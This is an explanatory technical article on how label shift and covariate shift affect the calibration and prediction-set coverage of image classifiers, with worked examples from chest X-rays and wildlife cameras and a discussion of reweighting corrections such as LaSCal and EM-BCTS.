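# Label shift and covariate shift in image classifiers: their effects on calibration and coverage, and correction by reweighting

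## Calibrated probabilities, prediction sets and the two kinds of shift

An image classifier assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. Its developers train and check it on labelled images from one distribution, the source, and users run it on images from another, the target. The two rarely match exactly. A mismatch can lower accuracy and can also make the classifier's uncertainty estimates unreliable. These estimates are usually either the class probabilities themselves or a prediction set, which is a list of classes meant to contain the true one with a stated probability such as 90%.

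In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) studied the detection of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used PadChest, a public collection in which 40% of the scans come from one scanner and 60% from another, and varied the scanner mix of the test images, the share of pneumonia cases, or both. A hospital sees both changes when it buys a new scanner and then has a wave of influenza in winter. A wildlife-camera model faces similar changes when a camera is replaced or when the model is used at a site where deer outnumber foxes. The two kinds of change can move the outputs of an unchanged classifier in similar ways.

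Below, x stands for an image and y for its true class; p denotes source probabilities and q target probabilities.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In an example from *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023), if a calibrated model predicts an 80% chance of flu, 80 out of 100 patients with similar symptoms should have it. Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. If 10% of X-rays show pneumonia, a model that outputs 10% for every image is perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying which X-rays show it.

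With more than two classes, calibration can be defined in more than one way. In what follows, f_k(x) is the probability the classifier assigns to class k, c(x) is the class with the highest probability, and m(x) is that probability.

- **Top-label calibration:** P(Y = c(X) | c(X), m(X)) = m(X). Among images labelled "fox" at 80%, 80% are foxes.
- **Class-wise calibration:** P(Y = k | f_k(X)) = f_k(X) for every class k. This also covers the probabilities of classes that did not come first.
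- **Canonical calibration:** P(Y = k | f(X)) = f_k(X) for every k, where f(X) is the whole vector of probabilities.

Much of the literature uses "top-label" more loosely, without conditioning on the predicted class. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, call this looser version confidence calibration and show how little it can guarantee. In their example, half the patients get a 60% prediction of disease 1 and have it 20% of the time. The other half get a 60% prediction of disease 2 and always have it. The predictions are right exactly 60% of the time overall, but 60% is the wrong probability for both groups. They found a milder case in a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the network's confidence was between 50% and 60%, its overall accuracy matched its confidence, but accuracy was about 20% when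 it predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another. Such errors cancel only while the mix of cases stays the same. If the first group grew to 80% of the patients, the 60% predictions would be right only 36% of the time.

Canonical calibration implies the other two, as *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers* (2020) proves. Class-wise calibration does not imply top-label calibration, since *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that rare classifiers are class-wise calibrated but not even confidence calibrated. Canonical calibration is the strongest form, but testing it takes a lot of data. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that the number of samples needed to tell a canonically calibrated classifier from a badly miscalibrated one is exponential in the number of classes, and Gupta and Ramdas put the practical limit at four or five classes.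 Most published measurements therefore concern the weaker forms.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE: the average absolute gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency. For top-label calibration it is

ECE = E | P(Y = c(X) | c(X), m(X)) − m(X) |.

Since a network rarely outputs the same number twice, practitioners estimate ECE by grouping predictions into bins, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weighting the gaps by bin size. Binning can only hide calibration error, and it can hide nearly all of it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes a two-class model that gives every image a different output very close to 50%, although each image's class is certain. The model's true ECE is one half, but its ECE over two bins is almost zero. A low binned ECE is therefore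 weak evidence of good calibration unless the bins are reasonably fine and well filled.

All of these errors are averages over a distribution of images and classes, so the same classifier can be calibrated under p and miscalibrated under q.

### Split conformal prediction

Prediction sets come with a guarantee that holds even if the classifier is inaccurate. The standard construction, split conformal prediction, requires a tolerated error rate α and a calibration set of n labelled source images not used in training.

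1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is large when class y fits image x badly according to the classifier. A common choice is one minus the probability assigned to y. Compute it for every calibration image, using the image's true class.
2. Sort the n scores and take the one at position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, counting from the smallest and rounding the position up. This is the threshold t.
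3. For a new image, compute the score of every class and return the set of classes with s(x, y) ≤ t.

If n = 999 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 15%, so an image rated 70% fox, 20% badger and 10% cat gets the set {fox, badger}.

The formula uses n + 1 because the new image's true-class score is ranked together with the n calibration scores. If nothing distinguishes the new image from the calibration images, and no scores tie, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1). The formula gives the smallest k that makes this probability at least 1 − α. With a 90% target and fewer than nine calibration images, no k up to n is large enough, and the method has to return every class.

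The result is the coverage guarantee P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where C(X) is the set for a new image. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, add an upper bound of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) when no scores are tied, so coverage in the example is between 90% and 90.1%. The probability is over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new image. A poor classifier gets the same coverage as a good one, but its sets are larger.

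The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration images and the new image leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Calibration images drawn from p and a new image drawn from q are generally not exchangeable.

Coverage is an average over images, whereas calibration concerns each stated probability, so either can fail without the other. For example, replacing every probability f in a calibrated two-class model with f²/(f² + (1 − f)²) turns 80% into 94% and makes the model badly overconfident. But the order of the scores does not change, so the prediction sets and their coverage stay the same.

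Conversely, a pneumonia model could lose coverage even if all its probabilities were exactly right. For example, 80% of source images might be clear, with 99% probability on one class, and the other 20% ambiguous, with probabilities split 60 to 40. With a large calibration set and a target of 90% coverage, the prediction set would include every class with a probability of at least 60%, and coverage would be 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.6, or about 91%. If ambiguous images made up 80% of the target data, coverage would drop to 68%, although every probability would still be right. Average coverage can also hide differences in class coverage, which is the coverage among images of one true class.

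Podkopaev and Ramdas treat calibrated probabilities and prediction sets as complementary. In a two-class problem, a calibrated probability is the better output because a set that lists both classes is not much help. As the number of classes grows, calibration guarantees weaken and prediction sets become more attractive.

### Label shift and covariate shift

The joint distribution of images and classes factors in two ways:

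p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x).

Under label shift, the class proportions change, so q(y) ≠ p(y), but the distribution of images within each class stays the same, so q(x|y) = p(x|y). Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes, so q(x) ≠ p(x), but the probability of each class given the image stays the same, so q(y|x) = p(y|x).

Knowing whether the class causes the image or the image determines the label helps in deciding which shift is plausible. If the class causes the image, as a disease causes shadows on an X-ray, a change in how common the disease is should not change how each case looks, so label shift is the natural assumption. If the image determines the label, a change in which images arrive should not change the labelling rule, so covariate shift is more natural. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether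 someone could have changed the label by editing the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change a biopsy result, so biopsy labels cause the image. It could well change a dermatologist's label of "suspicious" or "benign" if the dermatologist judged by eye.

For chest X-rays, the test can give either answer for the same disease, depending on who wrote the label and what information they had. Besides PadChest, Roschewitz and colleagues used a pneumonia collection that radiologists had relabelled for pneumonia-like opacities, and those labels depend on the image. The PadChest labels come from radiology reports, which Castro and colleagues consider a hard case because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests. The distinction matters in practice because Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, require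 users of their correction for changed prevalence to verify first that the label causes the image.

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that the label shift and covariate shift assumptions can both hold when the image determines the class. Clear daylight photographs of deer and foxes nearly meet this condition.

### Where the names mislead

Label shift changes the distribution of images as well as labels, because q(x) is the sum over classes of q(y) p(x|y). Suppose 80% of pneumonia X-rays and 10% of the others show an opacity. When pneumonia rises from 10% to 30% of patients, the share of X-rays with an opacity rises from 17% to 31%, even though the distribution of X-rays within each class stays the same. Label shift generally also makes q(y|x) differ from p(y|x), by an amount that depends on the class weights q(y)/p(y). Specialists sometimes get this wrong. Roschewitz and colleagues,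 for example, define prevalence shift as preserving P(Y|X), which is the condition for covariate shift.

Detecting a change in the images does not show which shift occurred, but which kind of test detects it is a clue. On mammograms, with 250 target examinations, Roschewitz and colleagues detected only 25% of scanner changes by comparing classifier outputs, but at least 80% by comparing image features from any trained encoder. Comparing outputs worked better for detecting changes in prevalence.

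Covariate shift can also change class proportions, so a jump in pneumonia cases doesn't prove label shift. If p(y|x) stays fixed, the target share of class y is the average of p(y|x) over target images, which can change when the distribution of images changes. Tasche (2022) works through a case with a single numerical feature in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*. The positive class makes up 30% of the source, and its probability rises with the feature. The feature's mean is 0.45 in the source and 2.5 in the target, and his formula gives a positive share of about 76% in the target.

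Tasche also shows that label shift still holds when each image is replaced by its classifier score, while covariate shift may not. If q(x|y) = p(x|y), then anything computed from the image, including the score, also keeps its distribution within each class. Under covariate shift, two kinds of image may receive the same score but have different true probabilities of pneumonia. If the target contains a larger share of one kind, the probability of pneumonia given the score changes even though the probability given the full image does not. Methods that use only scores can therefore rely on label shift much more safely than on covariate shift.

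The terms are most confused for blur, noise and new scanners, which researchers usually classify as covariate shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) restricts covariate shift to problems where the image determines the label, then names different scanners as a common cause of it in medical imaging. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) lists scanner differences under both covariate shift and "conditional shift", its name for a change in P(X|Y).

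Castro and colleagues place the patient's real anatomy between disease and image. Disease affects the anatomy, and the scanner turns the anatomy into an image. A new scanner changes the second step, so images of the same disease look different and q(x|y) differs from p(x|y). After this change in appearance, q(y|x) may or may not still equal p(y|x). For example, if a hazy lung field indicates pneumonia 70% of the time in the source data, a new scanner that makes healthy lungs look equally hazy lowers that figure, and the covariate-shift condition fails.

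The blur may instead be so distinctive that no source image resembles the blurred ones. The source data then provide no evidence for or against q(y|x) = p(y|x), because they contain no such x from which to learn the probability. Corrections for covariate shift reweight source images by the ratio q(x)/p(x), which is infinite for the blurred images. The coverage theorem that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove for reweighted sets requires this ratio to be finite. Castro and colleagues likewise see no guarantee for kinds of variation missing from the training data.

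Roschewitz and colleagues warn that using a correction designed for changed prevalence when the real cause is a change in the images may drastically worsen calibration.

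## How changed class proportions distort predicted probabilities, and the correction

When pneumonia becomes more common, a hazy X-ray is more likely to show pneumonia, although the X-ray looks the same. A classifier trained before the change keeps giving the old probability. If only the class proportions have changed, Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the error, and knowing the new proportions is enough to correct it.

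### The corrected posterior

On the source, Bayes' rule gives p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y) / p(x). Under label shift q(x|y) = p(x|y), so on the target it gives q(y|x) = q(y) p(x|y) / q(x). Dividing the second equation by the first yields

q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) · p(x)/q(x),

where w(y) = q(y)/p(y) is the class weight. The last factor is the same for every class, so it drops out of the odds between any two classes a and b:

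q(a|x) / q(b|x) = [w(a)/w(b)] · p(a|x) / p(b|x).

Label shift therefore multiplies the odds between two classes by the ratio of their weights, and the multiplier is the same for every image. Since the probabilities must sum to one,

q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σ_k w(k) p(k|x).

The usual reference for this formula is *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002), which describes it as well known. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) dates a special case for logistic regression to 1979 or earlier. The 2002 paper added a method for estimating the target proportions from unlabelled data. Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) write in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* that they first encountered the problem while classifying the pixels of remote-sensing images.

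In the earlier X-ray example, 80% of pneumonia cases and 10% of other patients show an opacity, and pneumonia rises from 10% to 30% of patients. The weights are 3 for pneumonia and 7/9 for no pneumonia, so the odds of pneumonia almost quadruple. The probability of pneumonia rises from 47% to 77% for an X-ray with an opacity, and from 2.4% to 8.7% for one without.

Correcting the probabilities can also improve accuracy, because it can change which class is most probable. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes. On test data where one class made up only 10% of examples, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%.

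With two classes, the correction never changes the order of the images, so an image with a higher predicted probability of pneumonia than another still has a higher one afterwards. Tasche uses this to show that the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, is the same on source and target under label shift. A real difference between the two areas therefore rules out label shift.

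With three or more classes, the correction can change how images rank by their probability for a class, and it can change a class's probabilities even if that class's share has stayed the same. Suppose that deer, foxes and badgers each make up a third of the source, while the target is one third deer, one sixth foxes and one half badgers. The weights are 1, 0.5 and 1.5. The deer probability should become 59% for an image rated 50% deer, 40% fox and 10% badger, but 43% for an image rated 50% deer, 10% fox and 40% badger. A correction that uses only the deer probability can't get both right.

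For the same reason, when there are more than two classes, class-wise calibration on the source doesn't guarantee an exact correction, but canonical calibration does. If the classes occur with frequencies f among source images with output vector f, then they occur with frequencies proportional to w(y) f_y among target images with that output. The classifier's outputs don't have to equal the true p(y|x) for each image. Even a model that outputs 10% pneumonia for every image comes out calibrated, since the formula turns its 10% into 30%, the target prevalence.

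### A two-class example

Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrate the problem with points drawn from two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, centred at (−1, 0) for class 0 and (1, 0) for class 1. The classes are equally common in the source, but the target is 20% class 0 and 80% class 1. The weights are therefore 0.4 and 1.6, and the odds of class 1 quadruple. If the source model gives class 1 a probability of s, the correct target probability is 4s/(1 + 3s).

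| Stated probability of class 1 | Correct probability on the target |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 |

The model is the best possible one for the source, where its probabilities are exact. On the target, however, between 73% and 86% of the points to which it gives a 40% to 60% probability of class 1 belong to that class. The best cutoff for predicting class 1 therefore moves from 0.5 to 0.2, which raises accuracy on the target from about 89% to 92%.

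On average, the uncorrected model gives class 1 a probability of about 70% on the target, where 80% of images belong to that class. Multiplying every probability by 80/70 would correct the average, but it would also turn 90% into about 103%. Tasche points out this problem with scaling, and also that many other transformations would produce the right average. Matching the new prevalence is therefore not enough to make the individual probabilities correct. The formula above follows from the assumption that the distribution of images within each class has not changed.

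### Errors that cancel in the overall confidence

Confidence calibration, the most common check of calibration, would show no error in this example. It is a looser version of top-label calibration that tests whether, for example, 90% of all predictions made with 90% confidence are right. Suppose 100 source images are rated 90% for class 1 and another 100 are rated 90% for class 0. Multiplying the number of images in each true class by that class's weight gives the corresponding target numbers.

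| Prediction | Truly class 1 | Truly class 0 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 at 90% | 144 | 4 | 97% |
| Class 0 at 90% | 16 | 36 | 69% |
| Both together | 160 | 40 | 90% |

The model is underconfident when it predicts class 1 and badly overconfident when it predicts class 0. But 180 of the 200 predictions are right, so its overall accuracy matches its stated confidence of 90%.

The same happens at every confidence level c and with any weights. If the classifier predicts each class with confidence c for equal numbers of source images, the weighted number of correct predictions is proportional to c·w(1) + c·w(0) and the weighted total to w(1) + w(0), so the weighted accuracy is c. The expected calibration error computed from pooled confidence is therefore zero. The class-wise error, which compares the predicted probability of class 1 with the frequency of class 1, is about 0.10.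 The errors don't cancel in this measure because it never pools images with a 90% probability of class 1 and images with a 10% probability. Strict top-label calibration, which considers each predicted class separately, also fails.

The errors cancel only if the source contains as many images with a class 1 probability of c as with a probability of 1 − c. The two clouds meet this condition because reflecting every point through the origin swaps the classes. If these counts differ and the class weights also differ, the share of correct predictions at confidence c is no longer c. The condition implies that the classes are equally common in the source, but equal class sizes don't guarantee it, since one class may be easier to recognise than the other. With more classes, the errors cancel if the source distribution stays the same when each class is relabelled as the next in a cycle. A real benchmark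 with equal class sizes is likely to meet the condition only approximately, so some of the miscalibration should be visible.

The pneumonia example has no such symmetry. "No pneumonia" is the most probable class for every X-ray in the source, with 53% confidence if the X-ray shows an opacity and 98% if it doesn't. After pneumonia becomes more common, these predictions are right 23% and 91% of the time, respectively. The pooled confidence error is about 0.14, the same as the class-wise error.

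A hospital that compares only average confidence with accuracy could miss a large change in prevalence or detect it immediately, depending on its source data. In the two-cloud example, average confidence and accuracy both stay at 89%, so the hospital would miss the change.

### Why covariate shift is different

A model that outputs the true p(y|x) stays calibrated under strict covariate shift. Since q(y|x) = p(y|x), images with a 70% probability of pneumonia before the shift still have a 70% probability after it, even if such images become more or less common. Tasche describes covariate shift as fairly benign in principle because the classifier needs no change. The same model becomes miscalibrated under label shift.

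Real models lose calibration under covariate shift because their errors vary from image to image. Suppose a model gives 70% to two kinds of X-ray, and the true probability of pneumonia is 90% for one kind and 50% for the other. If the source contains equal numbers of each, the model is calibrated at 70%. If the second kind makes up 80% of these X-rays in the target, the true probability averages 58%. Correcting the 70% score requires information about the mix of images that receive it. Under label shift, the class weights are sufficient if the model was canonically calibrated on the source.

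Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, applied several methods designed for covariate shift to text classifiers while gradually replacing reviews from one website with reviews from another. None had a better average rank than Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to labelled source data and does not adjust for the shift. These methods did beat Platt scaling when the model had learned from reviews of businesses and the new reviews were about films, probably the largest change in the experiment.

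### Reweighting the bins

For classifiers that are not calibrated to begin with, Podkopaev and Ramdas apply the correction to observed class frequencies:

1. Group the labelled calibration images into bins according to the classifier's output, and count the images of each class in each bin.
2. Multiply each count by the weight of its class.
3. Divide by the weighted total for the bin, and give the resulting probabilities to every target image that falls in the bin.

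If a bin in the two-class example contains 480 images of class 1 and 520 of class 0, the weighted counts are 768 and 208, so class 1 gets a probability of 79%. With the true source frequencies and weights, the corrected probability is exact for every bin, however poor the classifier, because label shift doesn't change the proportion of each class's images that fall in each bin.

In practice, both the frequencies and the weights are estimates. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove a limit on the resulting error in each bin, added up over the classes:

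target error ≤ 2κ · (source error) + 2 · (largest error in any weight) / (smallest nonzero weight).

The condition number κ is the largest weight divided by the smallest nonzero weight. It is 1 without label shift and 4 in the example, where the upper bound on the target error is eight times the source error even if the weights are exact. With ten bins of 1,000 images each, the source guarantee limits the error in each probability to 5.5 percentage points, with a 90% chance of holding for all bins at once. The corresponding target limit is 44 points, too loose to be of much use.

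Typical errors are much smaller than this. The slope of 4s/(1 + 3s) is 4 near s = 0, 0.64 at s = 0.5 and 0.25 near s = 1. A small error in the source frequency can therefore grow fourfold for images that looked very unlikely to belong to the class that is now common, but it shrinks for most others. Errors in the weights also typically have less effect than the theorem allows. If someone estimates the new share of class 1 at 75% instead of 80%, a stated 50% becomes 75% when it should be 80%. That is an error of 5 points, while the theorem allows 25 from this source.

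A large κ is still a good reason for caution. If one species falls from 10% to 1% of a wildlife camera's images while another rises from 1% to 10%, κ is at least 100. The correction then depends heavily on the few source images of the second species.

In their own simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas replaced the perfect model with a standard linear classifier fitted to data and used bins with equal numbers of images. The reweighted probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated on the target, and using estimated instead of true weights made little difference. Without reweighting, the probabilities from the same bins were clearly miscalibrated. The test was favourable because there were only two classes.

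### Calibrating on the source first

With many classes, there are too many bins to fill, so it is more practical to adjust the network's outputs with a few fitted parameters. Reweighting alone is not enough, because neural networks are often overconfident even without a shift. Suppose a network gives class 1 a probability of 10% where the true source frequency is 20%. The weights from the two-class example turn 10% into 31%, but the right answer is 50%, so the error grows from 10 percentage points to 19.

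*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that the optimal way to recalibrate under label shift is to apply the optimal recalibration for the source distribution and then correct for the shift. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) likewise finds that correcting only for the changed class proportions is not enough when the original probabilities are miscalibrated.

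Recalibrating with a single temperature also fails. Temperature scaling divides the network's logits (its raw outputs) by a number T before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, this multiplies the log-odds by a constant, whereas label shift adds a constant to them. A predicted probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, which stay zero at every temperature, so no T can produce the required 80%.

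Godau and colleagues fit a single temperature and a constant for each class, weighting each labelled image by its class weight. They tested this on 30 medical image tasks with up to eight classes. The development data were balanced, and the largest class in the deployment data was up to ten times as common as the smallest. Class-wise calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, even with temperature scaling, but stayed close to zero with the added constants and weights. On the 24 two-class tasks, the error rate fell by an average of 25% compared with no recalibration. The results held up when they slightly perturbed the prevalences given to the method.

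Developers seem to rarely use such corrections. Among 53 papers that used any of these datasets, Godau and colleagues found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration. The correction requires an estimate of the new prevalences, which could come from medical records. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), also based on 30 medical tasks, reports that unlabelled deployment data can supply accurate estimates.

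### LaSCal

Users may also want to know how badly calibrated a model is on the target before they have any target labels. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, in *LaSCal*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, estimate this error and use it to choose a temperature. Their starting point is the identity

q(Y = k | f_k = z) = w(k) · p(f_k = z, Y = k) / q(f_k = z).

Labelled source images provide the joint probability in the numerator, and unlabelled target images provide the denominator. An existing method supplies the weight. For example, suppose a bin contains 100 of 1,000 source images, 50 of them in class 1, and 100 of 1,000 target images. With a weight of 1.6 for class 1, about 80 of the 100 target images should belong to that class, an estimated frequency of 80%. Averaging the gap between this frequency and the stated probability over target images gives the class-wise calibration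 error.

Ordinary temperature scaling chooses the temperature T that best fits labelled source images, while LaSCal chooses the T that minimises the estimated target error. Neither method changes the most probable class for any image, so accuracy stays the same and LaSCal misses the accuracy gain from the full correction. LaSCal's single temperature also leaves a two-class probability of 50% unchanged.

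Popordanoska and colleagues compared it with several alternatives. TransCal chooses a temperature under the assumption of covariate shift. EM-BCTS fits a temperature and a constant for each class on the source, then estimates the new class proportions. The datasets were CIFAR-10, its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and iWildCam, a collection of wildlife camera photographs restricted here to 20 common classes. In the source versions of the two CIFAR datasets, the largest class had ten times as many images as the smallest. All three targets were balanced. The figures below are class-wise calibration errors, summed over classes, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four networks.

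| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 10.62 | 70.47 | 19.36 |
| Temperature scaling on the source | 4.88 | 28.54 | 17.33 |
| TransCal | 6.53 | 56.37 | 14.67 |
| EM-BCTS | 4.39 | 26.43 | 19.31 |
| LaSCal | 4.63 | 5.87 | 14.71 |

On CIFAR-10, LaSCal is slightly better than temperature scaling and slightly worse than EM-BCTS. On iWildCam, it ties with TransCal on average, although it has the lower error for three of the four networks. Its only large advantage is on CIFAR-100, and that result is questionable. Popordanoska and colleagues noticed that LaSCal's temperatures there were considerably higher than those of related methods, and suspected that the optimisation process was the cause.

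The bins may partly explain this. Each of the 15 equally filled bins contains nearly 7% of the images, but each of the 100 classes makes up only 1% of the target, so at most about 15% of the images in a bin can belong to one class. The formula compares this share with each image's own probability, which means that a justified probability of 90% counts as a large error. A high temperature flattens the probabilities and reduces the measured error, even if the flatter probabilities are less informative. The CIFAR-100 figure is therefore weak evidence that LaSCal gives better probabilities when there are many classes.

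They also adapted the method to top-label error and report that it outperformed the alternatives on iWildCam and on a set of Amazon reviews.

The evidence for the error estimate itself is stronger. It comes largely from Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue with and without tumours. Popordanoska and colleagues used it to compare the label-free estimate with the error measured from labels, but not to compare LaSCal with other methods. The source had five tumour-free images for every tumour image, and they shifted the target in steps until it had four tumour images for every tumour-free one. The estimate stayed close to the measured error, though it became more variable as the shift grew. With 1,000 images it was too high, and they suggest that an accurate estimate needs about 4,000. In an earlier version of the work, using the true class weights instead of estimated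 ones improved the estimates.

Moreo later ran an independent comparison under label shift, using four types of classifier on ten two-class tabular datasets. He varied the share of positive cases in the test samples from 0% to 100% and ranked 16 methods by calibration error. EM-BCTS had the best average rank, 5.48, followed by the same method without the initial calibration at 5.71. A new method, DMCal, came third at 5.77. It estimates the new prevalence by matching histograms of the classifier's scores, then reweights the bins much as Podkopaev and Ramdas do. LaSCal had an average rank of 7.11, TransCal 8.80 and Platt scaling 9.75.

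The top three methods all adjust the probabilities for the new prevalence, which rescaling by a temperature cannot do. For the neural networks in the comparison, EM-BCTS had a lower error than LaSCal on nine of the ten datasets. LaSCal did best with naive Bayes, a simple classifier known for producing poor probabilities. The two-class arithmetic is the same for images, although these datasets were not image data.

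Moreo also tried LaSCal as the initial calibration step, before estimating the new proportions and correcting the probabilities. This often made results unstable, and the average rank worsened to 7.78. He suggests that the second step needs probabilities calibrated for the source, whereas LaSCal has already adjusted them to the target.

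## How each shift moves the coverage of prediction sets

Split conformal prediction keeps its source threshold t in deployment, so coverage on the target is the share of target images whose true-class score is at most t. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, point out that a shift of any type affects coverage only through the distribution of these scores. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) defines the coverage gap as the difference between the source and target distribution functions of the scores at t. Scores can therefore change a great deal without affecting coverage if they stay on the same side of t.

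Grouping the target images by true class gives

coverage = Σ_y q(y) c(y),

where c(y) is the coverage of class y. On the source, p(y) takes the place of q(y), and the sum is close to 1 − α if the calibration set is large. Coverage can change because the proportions change, because the class coverages change, or both.

### When only the class proportions change

Under label shift, the scores within each class keep their distribution. Each c(y) therefore stays the same, and coverage changes by

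Σ_y (q(y) − p(y)) c(y).

The class proportions p(y) and q(y) each add up to one, so the differences q(y) − p(y) add up to zero. The change in average coverage would therefore be the same if every class's coverage were five points higher. It depends only on how coverage differs between classes, and if every class has 90% coverage, no label shift can change the average. The change also equals the covariance, over source images, between the class weight w(y) and the class coverage. Average coverage falls when the classes that become more common tend to have lower coverage, and rises when they tend to have higher coverage.

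A limit on the change follows. Let d be the total share of images that the growing classes gain, which is also the share that the shrinking classes lose. It equals half the sum of |q(y) − p(y)|, known as the total variation distance between p(y) and q(y). The loss is greatest if all the growing classes have the lowest class coverage and all the shrinking ones have the highest, so

|change in coverage| ≤ d · (max c − min c).

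Suppose 70% of a wildlife camera's photos show deer and 30% show foxes, and the prediction sets contain the true class for 99% of the deer photos but only 70% of the fox photos. Coverage is then 90.3%, which meets a 90% target. The table shows coverage at sites with other proportions.

| Deer | Foxes | Coverage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 90.3% | – |
| 30% | 70% | 78.7% | −11.6 points |
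| 90% | 10% | 96.1% | +5.8 points |

Deer and foxes look the same at all three sites, so the classifier handles each species exactly as well as before. With two classes, the change in overall coverage equals the limit. Each species' share of the images changes by 40 percentage points and the class coverages differ by 29 points, so overall coverage changes by 0.4 × 29 = 11.6 points.

Correia and Louizos also give a limit for any kind of shift, which is the total variation distance between the full source and target distributions of images and labels. Under label shift this distance equals d, so their limit for the second site is 40 points. The factor for the spread of class coverages makes the limit much tighter, but measuring that spread requires enough labelled source images of each class.

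Coverage after a label shift is an average of the same class coverages, so it can't fall below the lowest of them, which is 70% for the deer and foxes. This minimum can be much lower when there are many classes. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes. On photographs of 196 car models, with no shift, its average coverage was 90% but its worst class had only 18%. If a label shift left only photographs of that car model, coverage would fall to 18%.

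Coverage can also be nearly equal across classes. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) simulated label shift with 10 and 60 classes and a 90% target. The largest class weight was on average four times the smallest with 10 classes and eight times with 60. Average coverage still stayed between 88.7% and 89.9%, and the class with the lowest coverage had at least 87.9%. They caution that the result is specific to their simulation and does not show that classifiers in general are insensitive to label shift.

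### What makes class coverages differ

Podkopaev and Ramdas remark that label shift has a less obvious effect on prediction sets than on calibration, and that coverage should fall little if the classes are almost perfectly separable. This follows from the limit above. If the classifier picks the right class for at least 98% of the images in every class, and the set always contains its pick, coverage in every class is between 98% and 100%. Even if label shift replaces 40% of the images with images from other classes, overall coverage changes by at most 0.8 percentage points.

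The condition that the set contains the most probable class matters because the standard construction doesn't ensure it. Suppose a classifier identifies every deer and fox correctly but is slightly less confident about some of the foxes. A threshold for 90% coverage has to exclude about 10% of the source images, and these could all be foxes. A third of the foxes would then get an empty set, so fox coverage would be 67% even though the classifier makes no mistakes. At the site with 70% foxes, average coverage would be about 77%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a variant that always includes the most probable class, which would raise coverage to 100% at both sites.

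Coverage can also differ between classes because some were more common than others in the source. In another simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas drew points from three round Gaussian clouds whose centres form an equilateral triangle, so that no class was inherently harder to recognise. The source proportions were 10%, 60% and 30%. A classifier that is optimal for this source favours the second class, which gives that class low scores and high coverage and lowers the coverage of the other two. The target proportions were 30%, 20% and 50%, and the uncorrected sets fell short of the nominal coverage. If the classes had been equally common in the source, the symmetry would have made their coverages equal, and no label shift could have changed the average.

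The two-cloud example from the discussion of calibration has this kind of symmetry, so the label shift that made its probabilities wrong does not change the coverage of its prediction sets.

### When appearance changes too

A new camera or a layer of dirt on the lens changes the class coverages themselves. If c′(y) is the new coverage of class y, the total change is

Σ_y (q(y) − p(y)) c(y) + Σ_y q(y) (c′(y) − c(y)).

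The first sum is the effect of the change in class mix, the same as under pure label shift. The second is the effect of changes in coverage within each class. Suppose a new camera lowers coverage from 99% to 90% for deer and from 70% to 50% for foxes.

| | Old camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| 70% deer, 30% foxes | 90.3% | 78.0% |
| 30% deer, 70% foxes | 78.7% | 62.0% |

If both changes happen, coverage falls by 28.3 points to 62.0%. The formula attributes 11.6 points to the mix and 16.7 to appearance. Changing the camera first would instead attribute 12.3 points to appearance and 16.0 to the mix, so neither split is the only correct one. Alone, the change in mix lowers coverage by 11.6 points and the change in appearance lowers it by 12.3. The remaining 4.4 points are lost only when the changes occur together, because the new camera lowers coverage most for foxes, and foxes have become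 common.

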